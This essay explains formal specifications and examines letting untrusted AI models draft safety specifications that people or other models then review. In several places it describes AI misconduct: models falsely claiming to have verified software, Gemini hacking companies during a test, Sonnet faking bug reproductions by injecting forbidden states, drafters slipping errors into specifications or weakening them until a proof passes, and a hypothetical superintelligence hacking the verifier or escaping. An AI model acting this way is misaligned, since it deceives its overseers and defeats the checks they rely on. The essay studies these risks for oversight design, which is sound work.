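# Untrusted AI models as drafters of formal safety specifications, and how their drafts can be checked

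## What a formal specification is and what a proof leaves unchecked

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system matches a precise description of how it should behave. Testing checks a program's results on some inputs, while a proof covers every input the description allows. Until recently, formal verification was impractical for most projects because experts needed years to write the proofs, and much of the work went into small, critical software such as cryptographic libraries.

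Language models have made proofs much easier to produce, and they can also write the programs and the specifications. A proof checker can verify a proof regardless of who wrote it, but it cannot determine whether the specification matches what people wanted. If a model wrote the specification, and nobody has good grounds to assume that it did so honestly, then people, tests or other models have to review it. How much such a review can establish depends first on what a specification is and how a proof uses it.

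### Requirement, specification, proof

A *requirement* is what people want a system to do or avoid, stated in ordinary language, such as "this function returns the largest number in a list." A *formal specification* states the requirement in a language with exact meaning, so that a machine can check a system against it. For a single function, the specification is usually a contract. Its *precondition* states the assumptions about the inputs, and its *postcondition* states what must be true of the result when those assumptions hold.

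Here is a first attempt at the largest number, in a notation close to that of Dafny, a programming language with verification built in:

```
method Largest(a: seq<int32>) returns (m: int32)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures  forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
```

The first line names the function, which takes a list `a` of 32-bit whole numbers and returns a 32-bit whole number `m`. The line starting with `requires` is the precondition that the list has at least one element, since an empty list has no largest number. The line starting with `ensures` is the postcondition that, for every position `i` in the list, the element at that position is no greater than `m`.

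This looks fine on a quick reading. But a program that ignores the list and always returns 2,147,483,647, the biggest number that fits in 32 bits, satisfies it, and a verifier would be right to accept that program. (With numbers of unlimited size no constant would work, but a program could return the true maximum plus one.) The specification is *too weak*: it permits behaviour that the requirement forbids. One more line repairs it:

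```
  ensures  m in a
```

Now the result must also be an element of the list. Together, the two postconditions allow only one answer. If two numbers both satisfied them, each would be in the list, so each would be at least as large as the other, and they would be equal. As far as the returned value goes, the contract is now *faithful*, meaning that it permits exactly what the requirement permits.

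The precondition needs the same care. Without it, the contract would also cover empty lists, and no program could satisfy the contract because an empty list has no elements. If somebody mistyped the precondition as `|a| < 0`, every program would satisfy the contract, because no list has negative length and so the contract would never apply. A specification that holds for a trivial reason like this is *vacuous*.

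A program can satisfy the repaired contract by setting `m` to the first element, then going through the list and replacing `m` whenever it meets a larger element. The proof uses a statement that stays true throughout: after the program has looked at the first *k* elements, `m` is one of them and none of them exceeds it. For *k* = 1 this is obvious. If it holds for *k*, it holds for *k* + 1, because either the new element is no larger than `m` and `m` stays the same, or the new element is larger than `m`, hence larger than everything before it, and becomes the new `m`. When *k* reaches the length of the list, the statement is the same as the two postconditions. A *verifier* is software that checks an argument of this kind step by step. Some verifiers, including Dafny's, also find many of the steps automatically.

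Even the repaired contract constrains only the returned value, so a program that takes a century to finish can satisfy it. In a language where a function may alter the list it receives, a program could also overwrite every element with zero and return zero. Both postconditions would be true of the altered list, so the contract would need another line forbidding changes to rule this program out.

### Why the author of a proof needs no trust, and the author of a specification does

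Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant, stores a proof as an object in which every step applies a rule of logic. A checker confirms that each step follows and rejects any that doesn't, so people can accept a proof without reading it or trusting its author. They do have to trust the checker, which is a reason to keep it small. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), by the language's chief architect, describes a small trusted kernel and proofs that users can export and check independently.

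Machine-checked proofs can greatly reduce how much people have to check themselves. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, or roughly one for every 250 lines of proof. The trusted lines contain the specifications and a mathematical description of how the processor executes instructions. They are part of the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. The trusted base also includes Lean's kernel and the physical processor, which has to behave as described.

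None of this protects against the author of the specification. A checker checks that a proof follows the rules of logic and, through the proof, that a program meets its specification. It can't check the specification against the requirement, because the requirement exists only in ordinary language or in somebody's head. An error in a proof makes the check fail, but an error in the specification can let the check succeed with a valid proof of the wrong statement, as it would for the program that always returns 2,147,483,647.

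Engineers who use models for this work also rely on people to check the specifications. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library whose code and proofs come entirely from language models, and its developers hold that neither needs human review. Models drafted the specifications too, but the developers had people review those by hand because the correctness of the whole library depends on them. In the Signal project, researchers and models wrote the specifications together and human experts reviewed every one, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind told Wired that he did not want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to taking an exam you wrote yourself.

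### From programs to AI systems

Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee from programs to AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general form. It argues that testing cannot deliver high confidence, because testers may fail to find dangerous behaviour, and a system that can detect the test environment may behave well only there. The paper draws a comparison with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

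Their alternative has three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its environment. It has to handle uncertainty of two sorts, the sort that comes with probabilities and the sort for which nobody can supply any.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof certificate, open to audit, that the system satisfies the safety specification relative to the world model.

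The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, for any input, or an upper bound on the probability of a violation, $P_W(\text{system violates } \varphi) \le \varepsilon$, where $W$ is the world model, $\varphi$ the safety specification and $\varepsilon$ a level of risk that society has decided to accept. Where neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues allow an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computation runs longer. They add that the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification, and any approximations in it should be conservative.

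The subscript $W$ means that everything the verifier establishes holds only inside the world model. If the model omits some way in which the system can do harm, the certificate stays valid and the harm can still happen. For the largest-number function, the "world" is just the definition of the programming language. For the Signal proofs, it is the description of the processor, which is why that description belongs to the trusted lines. For an AI system that controls machinery or deals with people, the model would have to include the machinery and the people, and safety properties of that outside world are much harder to write down. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI system never takes an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed. Formalizing this rule requires definitions of harm and causation. Theoretical proposals exist for both, but Dalrymple and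 colleagues concede that neither is easy to define, and suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them.

This is in some tension with one of their reasons for worrying about advanced AI, which is that people find it hard to formalise a goal without leaving a substantial gap between what they specify and what they intend. A safety specification can have the same gap, and a verifier does not close it.

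### The libcrux dispute

Well-documented faults in software with a formally verified core illustrate these distinctions. Libcrux, an open-source cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, includes ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both are standard algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Cryspen's researchers have formally verified many of the core modules of both.

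In November 2025 the engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux's ML-DSA code generated different keys and signatures from the same starting value, depending on the machine. The fault was in an unverified fallback for a processor instruction that some machines lack. The fallback passed the wrong arguments, which corrupted a hash function that the rest of the computation relied on. The main critique, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), recounts this incident and describes five more faults in libcrux and related libraries from Cryspen, which it calls "CE Labs".

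One of the five faults was in how the library hpke-rs numbers the messages it encrypts. The encryption is secure only if no number repeats, but the code kept the number in a 32-bit counter, which returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. Its overflow check compared the counter with a value too large for a 32-bit counter to reach, so the check could never trigger. Another fault concerned decryption. When a message fails its authenticity check, the verified decryption routine correctly returns an error. The unverified code around it crashed on that error, so one malformed message could bring down the process. The correct error handling was in the file, commented out.

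Symbolic Software says that formal verification is not designed to catch faults like the five it found, and that careful review and testing would have caught them. The first claim seems to understate what formal verification can do. "No message number occurs twice" is an easy property to state, and somebody could have tried to prove it of hpke-rs. The proofs missed the fault because their scope included neither the property nor that code.

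The cryptographer Karthikeyan Bhargavan replied for Cryspen a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He accepts that bugs keep turning up in the unverified parts, and admits that he introduced the faulty fallback himself. He also accepts that a proof of the source code covers the program that finally runs only if the compiler, the system libraries and the verification tools can be trusted. He reports that in HACL\*, an older verified library from which libcrux borrows, 245,000 lines of verified source produce 135,000 lines of low-level code, which is accompanied by 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Users found bugs mostly in the connecting code, but twice in nine years the developers found an error in the specifications themselves and had to change both code and proofs. He writes that nobody has so far found a bug in libcrux's verified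 code.

Proofs do find bugs. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that when Apple verified its own implementation of ML-DSA, the work exposed a missing step that could in rare cases produce wrong output. Conventional testing would probably have missed it, and Apple fixed it before release.

Symbolic Software replied to Bhargavan's claim about libcrux almost at once. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) identifies three errors inside the supposedly verified part, two of them in the specification of ML-KEM. ML-KEM shrinks numbers before sending them, and the receiver expands a *d*-bit number *y* by computing $q \cdot y / 2^d$, rounded to the nearest whole number, with $q = 3329$. To round a division in whole-number arithmetic, one adds half the divisor first, which here is $2^{d-1}$. The specification instead added 1664, the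 right amount for the shrinking function, where the divisor is 3329. As a result, zero expands to 832 instead of zero when *d* = 1. (Symbolic Software says the results are wrong for every input, which slightly overstates the problem, since zero still expands to zero when *d* = 11.) The second error left out a conversion step in encryption, so the specification added two polynomials in incompatible representations. In both places the running code was correct and the specification was wrong. The third error was a lemma, a stepping stone in a proof, which claimed that 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit.

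The verifier had reported no errors because the build settings made it accept the modules concerned without checking them. Cryspen's status table nevertheless listed the module with the false lemma as verified for correctness. The two specification errors had been present for eighteen months. A later post by Symbolic Software (2026) reports two departures from the published standard in the running ML-DSA code, which Cryspen fixed that March. It also reports a wrong specification that made some of the axioms behind the proofs false.

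*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) gives a final count of thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Nadim Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which publishes a competitor to hpke-rs, and the firm's posts are plainly angry. But anyone can check the technical findings by comparing the public code with the public standard. An advisory in the vulnerability database GCVE credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the faults that Cryspen fixed.

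If Cryspen had run the full check, it would have failed, and somebody would have looked for the reason. The code computed the right function and the specification defined a different one, and no sound proof can show that the two agree. Symbolic Software is therefore wrong to say that completed proofs would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. The mismatch was detectable because the mistake was in the specification and not in the code. If one author had put 1664 into both, the proof would have succeeded, and only a test against the standard's own examples or a careful reader could have caught the error before it reached users. A model that writes both the code and the specification can make the same mistake in both.

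## The proposal: an untrusted model drafts, others review

A model that writes a specification may also misstate the requirement on purpose. Several groups are trying to address this risk without keeping such models away from specifications altogether. They let a capable model write the draft, assume that the draft may be wrong or dishonest, and have people, programs or other models review it before any proof depends on it.

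Calling the model *untrusted* means only that the safety of the result must not depend on the model's honesty. Developers' own reports from 2026 give some reason for this caution. According to *Custom Prompts for Safer Code*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 documents cases in which that model falsely claimed to have verified software. Willison (2026) reports that Google has confirmed that its Gemini model hacked companies during a test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents.

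### From requirement to proof

An example from *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) shows the steps. The request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates" has two readings. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reading keeps one copy of each number and gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. The other removes every number that occurs more than once and gives [1, 3, 4]. Suppose the user wants the second.

1. The user states the requirement. Everybody has to trust the user here, since only the user knows what they want, but models can help them work it out. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, has AI agents look for gaps and inconsistencies in the prose and then interview the person who wants the system. The answers go into a revised requirement, still in ordinary language.
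2. The model drafts a formal specification. Nobody needs to trust it, provided that the next step works. For the second reading, Lahiri gives a postcondition in Python. In the notation of the largest-number example it comes to this, where `count(x, numbers)` is how often `x` occurs in the input:

   ```
   ensures forall x :: x in result ==> count(x, numbers) == 1
   ensures forall x :: count(x, numbers) == 1 ==> x in result
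   ```

3. Reviewers compare the draft with the requirement. The first line demands that every number in the result occur exactly once in the input, and the second that every such number appear in the result. This looks right, and Lahiri presents it as capturing the intent. But [1, 1, 3, 4] passes too, because neither line limits how often a number may appear in the result. People have to trust the reviewers to notice this and, if a reviewer is a model, to report it.
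4. The model revises the draft, here by adding that no number may occur twice in the result. The reviewers then have to check the whole text again, since a repair can introduce a new fault. A dishonest model also learns from each complaint what the reviewers look for.
5. Somebody with authority over the system approves the text. People have to trust that person's judgement about what the system is for.
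6. Somebody freezes the approved text by storing it where the models that write the program and the proof can't alter it. People have to trust the access controls, and also the build settings, which in libcrux made the verifier skip modules. Without a freeze, a model that fails to prove a statement could weaken the statement until a proof goes through. Hickey forbids this outright: the agents that carry out the work may never change what they have to prove.
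7. A model writes the program and the proof, and the verifier checks both against the frozen text. Here people have to trust the verifier and can ignore who wrote the proof.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether models can fix real software and prove the fix correct. In one setting, the model writes the specification itself, and an audit panel grades it. The instructions ask for preconditions that admit every input the corrected code should handle and postconditions that are true of the intended behaviour. The postconditions must also be tight enough that only a correct program can satisfy them, and Lahiri's two lines are not.

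Projects usually go through the steps more than once. *How to Solve Secure Program Synthesis* (Dougherty and colleagues, 2026) points out that people state a property in terms of a program's observable behavior, so they can't write it entirely separately from the program, and that software specifications change often during development. Every change unfreezes the text, and a team that reviews the first version carefully but approves later edits with little scrutiny loses much of the protection.

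### Who drafts and who reviews

Proposals differ mainly in who performs the second and third steps.

| Version | Who writes the specification | Who reviews it | What people must trust for its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding | A person | Other people, if anyone | The writer |
| People approve | The strong model | People | The reviewers |
| Weaker model reviews | The strong model | A weaker model | The weaker model's honesty and skill |
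| Smaller model elicits | A smaller model, with the users | The users | The smaller model and the users |
| No human review | The strong model | Automatic checks against existing code | The checks, and the code as a guide to what people want |

The physicist Max Tegmark calls the first version *vericoding*. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that models given a specification produced a program and a valid proof for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. When people also supplied the program and the model only had to prove it correct, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. Today's models probably do better, but the specification was supplied in all these tests. Vericoding gives a dishonest model no chance to tamper with the specification, but it requires a person who can write formal specifications for every job.

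If the model drafts and people approve, people need to read specifications but not write them. The developers of Verified Garbage work this way. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes it as the routine for whole organisations. Engineers would review only the specifications at the boundaries between modules, and every agent would remain "100% untrusted". The paper estimates that this would reduce human review by more than 90%, but nobody has yet measured the reduction.

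Hickey has tried this version at some scale. In five weeks he directed a handful of AI agents from application code down to a processor design, which he submitted for manufacture, and he read none of the proofs. For each component the agents delivered a program $P$, a specification $S$, and a *certificate* $S'$ that restates the specification in simpler vocabulary. Lean's kernel checked that $P$ satisfies $S$ and that $S$ implies $S'$. Therefore $P$ satisfies $S'$, and a reader who finds the certificate sufficient can rely on it even if $S$ is unreadable. The certificate can't overstate what the agents proved, but $S$ may be too strong without the reader noticing, because $S'$ can leave out some of its demands. The reader also still has to check the definitions that $S'$ uses.

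Over two weeks of the mathematical work, Hickey's log of design errors caught by the kernel and the agents reached number 256, and no incorrect proof entered the record. Some of the errors were in the statements to be proved. Any wrong statements that nobody caught would not be in the log. Hickey is also a formal-methods specialist reading specifications for his own project, and he doesn't claim that the method would work for others.

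The next two versions rely on a less capable model. People may have better grounds to trust such a model, for instance because tests suggest that it couldn't deceive them without being noticed. It can review what the strong model drafts, although *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) warns that model judges can miss subtle mistakes. Alternatively, the less capable model can draft the specification itself. Dougherty and colleagues imagine a smaller, more steerable model that works out with people which properties they want, while a powerful model writes the program and the proof but has no role in the specification.

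Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, drop human review of specifications entirely. In their introduction they call such review expensive and unreliable, without citing evidence. Their system, Specula, uses AI agents to write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time. Each specification contains a model of how the code behaves and *invariants*, properties that must hold in every state the model can reach. The agents derive both from the code, its documentation and its history, and must cite evidence for each invariant.

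Two mechanical checks replace the reviewer. One replays recorded runs of the real system in the TLA+ model, which has to permit everything the system did. An agent could pass this check by making the model permit almost anything, so the other check searches the model for states that break an invariant. For the storage system Kudu, an agent changed the model so that a server always overwrote the end of its log. The recorded runs replayed successfully, but the search found that a delayed message could now delete an already committed entry. When the search finds a violation and the model seems right, agents try to reproduce the violation in the real code.

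Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new, at a median cost of $57 per system. Cheng and colleagues reported 89 of the bugs, and developers have confirmed 68. The agents needed the checks, because they had to repair the TLA+ model for every system and revise invariants for 36 of them.

Those results concern bug hunting, where errors in a specification do limited damage. If an invariant is too strong, the attempt to reproduce the violation will usually expose the error. Specula misses a bug if an invariant is too weak, but the developers are no worse off. In a safety specification, the same weakness would produce a valid proof that gives false confidence. Cheng and colleagues concede that the invariants may not capture every property a system should have.

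Specula also treats the code and its history as evidence of what people want. The standard protocol behind MongoDB's replication requires a majority of servers to store an entry durably before it counts as committed. Specula found in the revision history that MongoDB's developers had deliberately relaxed this rule, so it adopted a weaker invariant. That was sensible, but a mistaken or malicious change with a plausible explanation could also have led Specula to weaken the invariant.

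Specula's results with weaker models are relevant to the two versions of the proposal that use a weaker model. In a comparison on five systems, Specula found 62 bugs with Claude Opus 4.8, 10 with Sonnet 4.6 and none with Haiku 4.5, so drafts from a smaller model may be much worse. Weaker models weren't more honest either. With Sonnet, 39 false bugs reached the reproduction stage, and for six of them the model faked a success by injecting illegal states into the running system, which its instructions forbade. Opus never did this. The weaker models were doing the work here, not reviewing it, but the result is still a reason not to treat a model as trusted merely because it is weak.

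### Why let a model draft at all

The main argument for having AI draft specifications is that too few people can write them. Miyazono (2025), in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, says a shortage of specialists hinders formal verification and suggests that AI could soon make up for it. Before building Specula, some of its developers had spent months writing TLA+ specifications for just two systems, the coordination service ZooKeeper and the operating-system kernel Asterinas.

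There seems to be demand for AI help with writing formal specifications. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, a TLA+ expert notes that 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub now contain the word "Claude", and infers that people had always been interested but lacked the skill. The expert also finds that the specifications beginners write with AI are "not good", so the drafts still need a reviewer who can judge them.

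The shortage becomes more pressing as proofs become easier to produce. Lahiri observes that verification tools go unused when there is no specification to verify against, while models produce code faster than people can review it. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* explains that once a program provably matches its specification, an attacker has to exploit either the gap between the specification and the world or a *side channel*, such as the time a computation takes. Reviewers no longer have to read the program, so they can spend that time on the specification.

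### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, a British government research funding agency, has a programme that depends on people and models writing specifications together. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024) proposed that people and frontier AI jointly build a "gatekeeper" to make other AI systems verifiably safe. ARIA also hoped to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

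Version 2.0 of the thesis, which the programme's director Nora Ammann published in May 2026, gives up part of that plan. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that AI advanced faster than ARIA had expected, so the agency moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to building tools for formal modelling and proof. She adds that international agreement on gatekeepers came to seem less likely to arrive in time, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, directed the programme when ARIA made the change. He said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected frontier models to develop, by default, many of the abilities the programme needed. The programme will therefore depend heavily on models that ARIA doesn't train.

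Ammann writes that as proof becomes cheaper, the trust base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to understand and audit. One strand of the programme is meant to deliver tools for this:

- Authoring tools should let people and models develop world models and specifications together, moving between ordinary language, formal text and diagrams.
- Elicitation tools should help people put their goals into words, including when the knowledge is tacit or several parties each hold a piece of it.
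- Auditing tools should bring edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions to the reviewers' attention.
- Other tools should record where each choice came from, and check during operation whether the world still behaves as the world model predicts.

If this works, a small team could steer and audit a much larger number of agents. The thesis so far reports no results for these aims. Another strand of the work is about how the people a system affects can decide how much risk a specification should allow.

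One of Ammann's open questions is how much help people can get from AI agents they don't blindly trust. She says this still depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are, so she evidently doesn't count on review to catch every bad draft. If it did, a dishonest drafter could waste time but do no other harm.

### Scalable formal oversight and its admitted flaws

Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono coined the term *scalable formal oversight* for using formal methods to control what AI produces. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* starts from the worry that alignment may be impossible and that people will still want to use very capable models. They would then need a way to audit the models' work, and formal verification offers one for code. It works the same way whichever model wrote the code. Where people can state the safety criteria formally, its reliability depends only on the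 formal method.

The post acknowledges three flaws. First, code that satisfies every stated property can still be dangerous in ways nobody specified or could specify formally, and a misaligned superintelligence might escape through the people who run its code. Second, it might hack the verifier. Third, many tasks don't involve code. The post later adds that specification is extremely hard even for experts, that nobody has come close to making it easy, and that the whole programme seems untenable until somebody does.

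One remedy for the first flaw is to specify more. Dougherty and colleagues consider specifying so much that only one program satisfies the specification and the untrusted model merely searches for it. But then people have to check that there is only one, and the specification becomes very long. A compromise would specify every detail of the code that handles credit cards and leave the screen layout to the model, but they note that screen layouts can cause security problems too.

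### Would the drafter already have to be safe?

Critics in online discussions of provably safe AI have raised a more basic objection. Suppose one AI turns "nobody can fly this plane into a building" into a formal specification, and a second AI writes the flight software with a proof that it complies. It doesn't matter if the second AI is malicious, because a simple program checks its proof, but there is no comparable check on the first AI's specification. If the specification is long and mathematically complex, people can't tell whether it means what they wanted, and an AI they could trust to write it would already have to be safe.

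The objection holds for any scheme that uses the draft without review. If others review it, the drafter no longer has to be safe, but the reviewers have to catch whatever it slipped in. Assuming that they will is weaker than assuming that the drafter is safe, and people can test it by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find. The assumption may still be false, particularly if checking a specification is about as hard as writing one.

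Review would still be necessary even if the drafter were perfectly aligned. Dougherty and colleagues remark that if alignment were enough, every dispute between an engineering manager and a product manager would mean that one of them was misaligned with society's values. People who want different things from a system have to resolve their disagreements themselves, and an honest draft at least shows them what those disagreements are.

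Defenders of provable safety reply that many useful specifications are simple and need to be written only once, such as rules against reading memory outside a list's bounds or exposing private information. Dougherty and colleagues call the promise of reusable specification libraries generally misleading. Each side seems right about one of these examples. A bounds violation is the same thing in every program written in a given language, so experts can write that rule once and check it thoroughly. But a rule against exposing private information has no definite meaning until somebody specifies which information is private in a particular program and who may see it.

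A commenter on the post about scalable formal oversight argues that better specification tools only move the problem, because no check within the formal system can show whether the specification captures the world. The post's author agreed. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes gaps at every level, from the properties people care about through specification and implementation to physical reality.

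Some practitioners avoid model-written specifications where they can. One Lean user said in a forum discussion that they write their top-level theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes are their own and, they hope, random. Reviewers have a fair chance of looking where a random mistake happens to be, but a dishonest drafter can deliberately put an error where nobody will check.

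Writing theorem statements by hand suits pure mathematics, where they are usually short and rest on standard definitions. Dougherty and colleagues observe that in software verification, the statement has to include a formal description of the whole codebase.

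## Whether a specification is easier to check than to write

The plan to let an untrusted model draft specifications assumes that a person can reach a faithful specification with less work by reviewing a model's draft than by writing one. Testing this means comparing the work of reviewing with the work of writing by hand, not with the model's effort, because models write very fast. One engineer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that reviewing an AI-written program by hand typically takes three to four times as long as generating it. Reviewing could still save time if writing the program by hand would take ten times as long as generating it.

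Checking a draft specification can mean establishing that it is well formed and consistent, refuting it if it is bad, or certifying it if it is good. Machines can do most of the consistency checking, and a single counterexample refutes a bad draft. A safety argument depends on certifying that the draft is good, which is much harder.

### What a reviewer has to establish

Call a pair of an input and an output a *behaviour*. Let $R$ be the set of behaviours that the requirement permits, and $S$ the set that the specification permits. If the requirement doesn't cover some input, every output for it counts as permitted. The same goes for inputs that the specification's precondition excludes. Then a specification is

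- too weak if $S \setminus R$ is not empty, so that it permits some behaviour the requirement forbids;
- too strong if $R \setminus S$ is not empty, so that it forbids some behaviour the requirement permits;
- faithful if $S = R$.

A specification can be both too strong and too weak. Suppose a draft specification for sorting requires only that the output be strictly increasing and as long as the input. It is too strong because it rejects [1, 1, 2], the correct output for [2, 1, 1], and too weak because it accepts [4, 5, 6] as an output for [3, 1, 2].

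A precondition that is too strict makes the specification as a whole too weak. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of binary search, where a program has to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. One of their wrong specifications requires the list to be strictly increasing, so it permits any answer for lists with repeated numbers.

(Researchers often call these properties *soundness* and *completeness*, but they don't agree on which is which. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), a sound specification is one that isn't too weak. For Lahiri, it is one that isn't too strong.)

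A reviewer can check consistency without $R$, by asking whether any input satisfies the precondition and whether every such input has at least one output that satisfies the postcondition. No algorithm can answer these questions for every specification, but evidence is often easy to find. One input that satisfies the precondition settles the first question, and a program that provably finishes and meets the specification settles the second. The mistyped precondition `|a| < 0` fails this check because no list satisfies it, but a draft that is far too weak can still pass.

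To refute a draft, a reviewer needs one behaviour on which $S$ and $R$ differ. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* uses a task where a program must return the last position at which a list drops, or −1 if it never does. One candidate formula accepts every correct answer but also accepts −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], where the correct answer is 1 (counting from zero). Another candidate rejects −1 for lists that never drop. A machine can confirm which answers each formula accepts. Someone who knows the requirement has to judge whether those answers are correct, but this takes only seconds for one short list.

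To certify a draft, the reviewer has to know that *every* behaviour is in $S$ exactly if it is in $R$. No number of examples establishes this when there are infinitely many behaviours, and a machine can't prove it because $R$ isn't written down. If somebody wrote $R$ down formally as $R'$, a machine could prove that $S = R'$, but a person would still have to certify that $R' = R$, which is the same task.

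A proof also supports a claim about infinitely many cases, yet it is easy to check. Donaldson's memoir *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains why. Proofs are hard to find, and the verified operating-system kernel seL4 has about 165,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. But a proof is a finite text, and a machine can check each step against fixed rules. Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years, whereas a proof checker would have rejected it at the faulty step. A checker would still accept a correct proof of a misstated theorem, so Donaldson urges special care before letting AI write both specifications and proofs.

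For safety, the half of $S = R$ that matters more is $S \subseteq R$ (the specification isn't too weak), rather than $R \subseteq S$ (it isn't too strong). Let $P$ be the set of behaviours that the finished program can produce. People want $P \subseteq R$, and a verifier establishes $P \subseteq S$, which is enough if $S \subseteq R$. If the specification is too strong, a correct program will fail to verify and somebody will probably ask why, but if it is too weak, the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look. In the extreme case, which *SpecRL* (2026) mentions, the postcondition is `ensures true` and any program passes.

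### Sorting, one condition at a time

Sorting shows what a reviewer has to think of. The requirement is "put this list of whole numbers in order, smallest first." With `a` as the input and `s` as the result, a drafter might write any of these conditions:

```
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]  // in order
ensures |s| == |a|                                        // same length
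ensures forall x :: x in s <==> x in a                    // same set of values
ensures multiset(s) == multiset(a)                        // each value as often
```

A *multiset* records how often each value occurs in a list, but not the order of the values. The table adds the conditions one at a time.

| Draft | Wrong result it accepts | What the reviewer has to think of |
|---|---|---|
| In order | [] for any input | The result has to depend on the input |
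| In order, same length | [0, 0, 0] for [3, 1, 2] | The values have to come from the input |
| In order, same length, same set of values | [1, 2, 2] for [2, 1, 1] | The input may contain repeated values |
| In order, each value as often | None | |

The draft that only requires order has a postcondition that never mentions `a`, which even a simple program could flag. A draft that also mentions the length of `a` would pass that check, but almost any made-up list that is in order and has the right length shows that the draft accepts wrong outputs.

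The flaw in the draft that requires the same set of values is much harder to find. The draft is correct for every list without repeats, because *n* different values filling *n* places must each appear once, and only one order is allowed. A reviewer who tests it on [3, 1, 2] could check every possible output and find nothing wrong. The draft fails only when the input contains a repeated value and at least one other value, which takes at least three elements. Rereading the three conditions does little to help a reviewer think of such an input, because correct sorting satisfies all of them.

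If a postcondition consists of conditions $A_1, \dots, A_n$, the specification permits only the behaviours that satisfy all of them, so $S = A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_n$. A reviewer can check whether each condition allows every behaviour the requirement permits. If they all do, then $R \subseteq A_i$ for every $i$, hence $R \subseteq S$, and the specification isn't too strong. But reading line by line can't establish $S \subseteq R$, because that depends on whether a condition is missing. Every wrong draft in the table would pass a line-by-line reading.

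The correct draft has only two conditions, because if each value appears as often in the output as in the input, the two must also have the same length and the same set of values. A sorting example in *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) likewise requires the result to be sorted and to have the same elements as the input. A faithful specification isn't necessarily longer than an unfaithful one, so a reviewer can't judge a specification's completeness by its length.

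Even the correct draft is sufficient only for sorting numbers. If a program sorts customer records by age, the draft allows two customers of the same age to come out in either order. Some users don't care, but others want ties to keep their original order. A reviewer can't tell from the draft which kind of user wrote the requirement.

Published specifications also have gaps of this kind. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) reports faults in the specifications of an existing Dafny benchmark. One specification did not constrain the length of the output array, and another described only successful outcomes. Lahiri shows a Dafny specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong" but that scored as incomplete on an automated measure.

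### Reasons to expect an advantage

A specification can be much shorter than the program because it defines what the result must be and leaves out how to compute it. Two lines are enough to specify sorting, however elaborate the algorithm. A specification can also stay the same while the program changes. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) describes a case study in online banking in which nobody read the generated code line by line. A single conservation property, that money is neither created nor destroyed, carried over unchanged with its proof from one-time to scheduled transfers, although the code grew substantially. The paper presents this as case-study evidence, not as a measurement. The property is also short partly because it is weak, since a program that sends everybody's payments to the wrong account would still satisfy it.

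CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, suggests a smaller saving. Donaldson gives its size as about 6,000 lines of compiler, 4,000 lines defining the source, intermediate and target languages, and 32,000 lines of proof. Reviewers can skip the proof and the compiler, but the definitions alone are two-thirds as long as the compiler. (They can skip the intermediate languages too, since the final theorem relates only the source to the target.)

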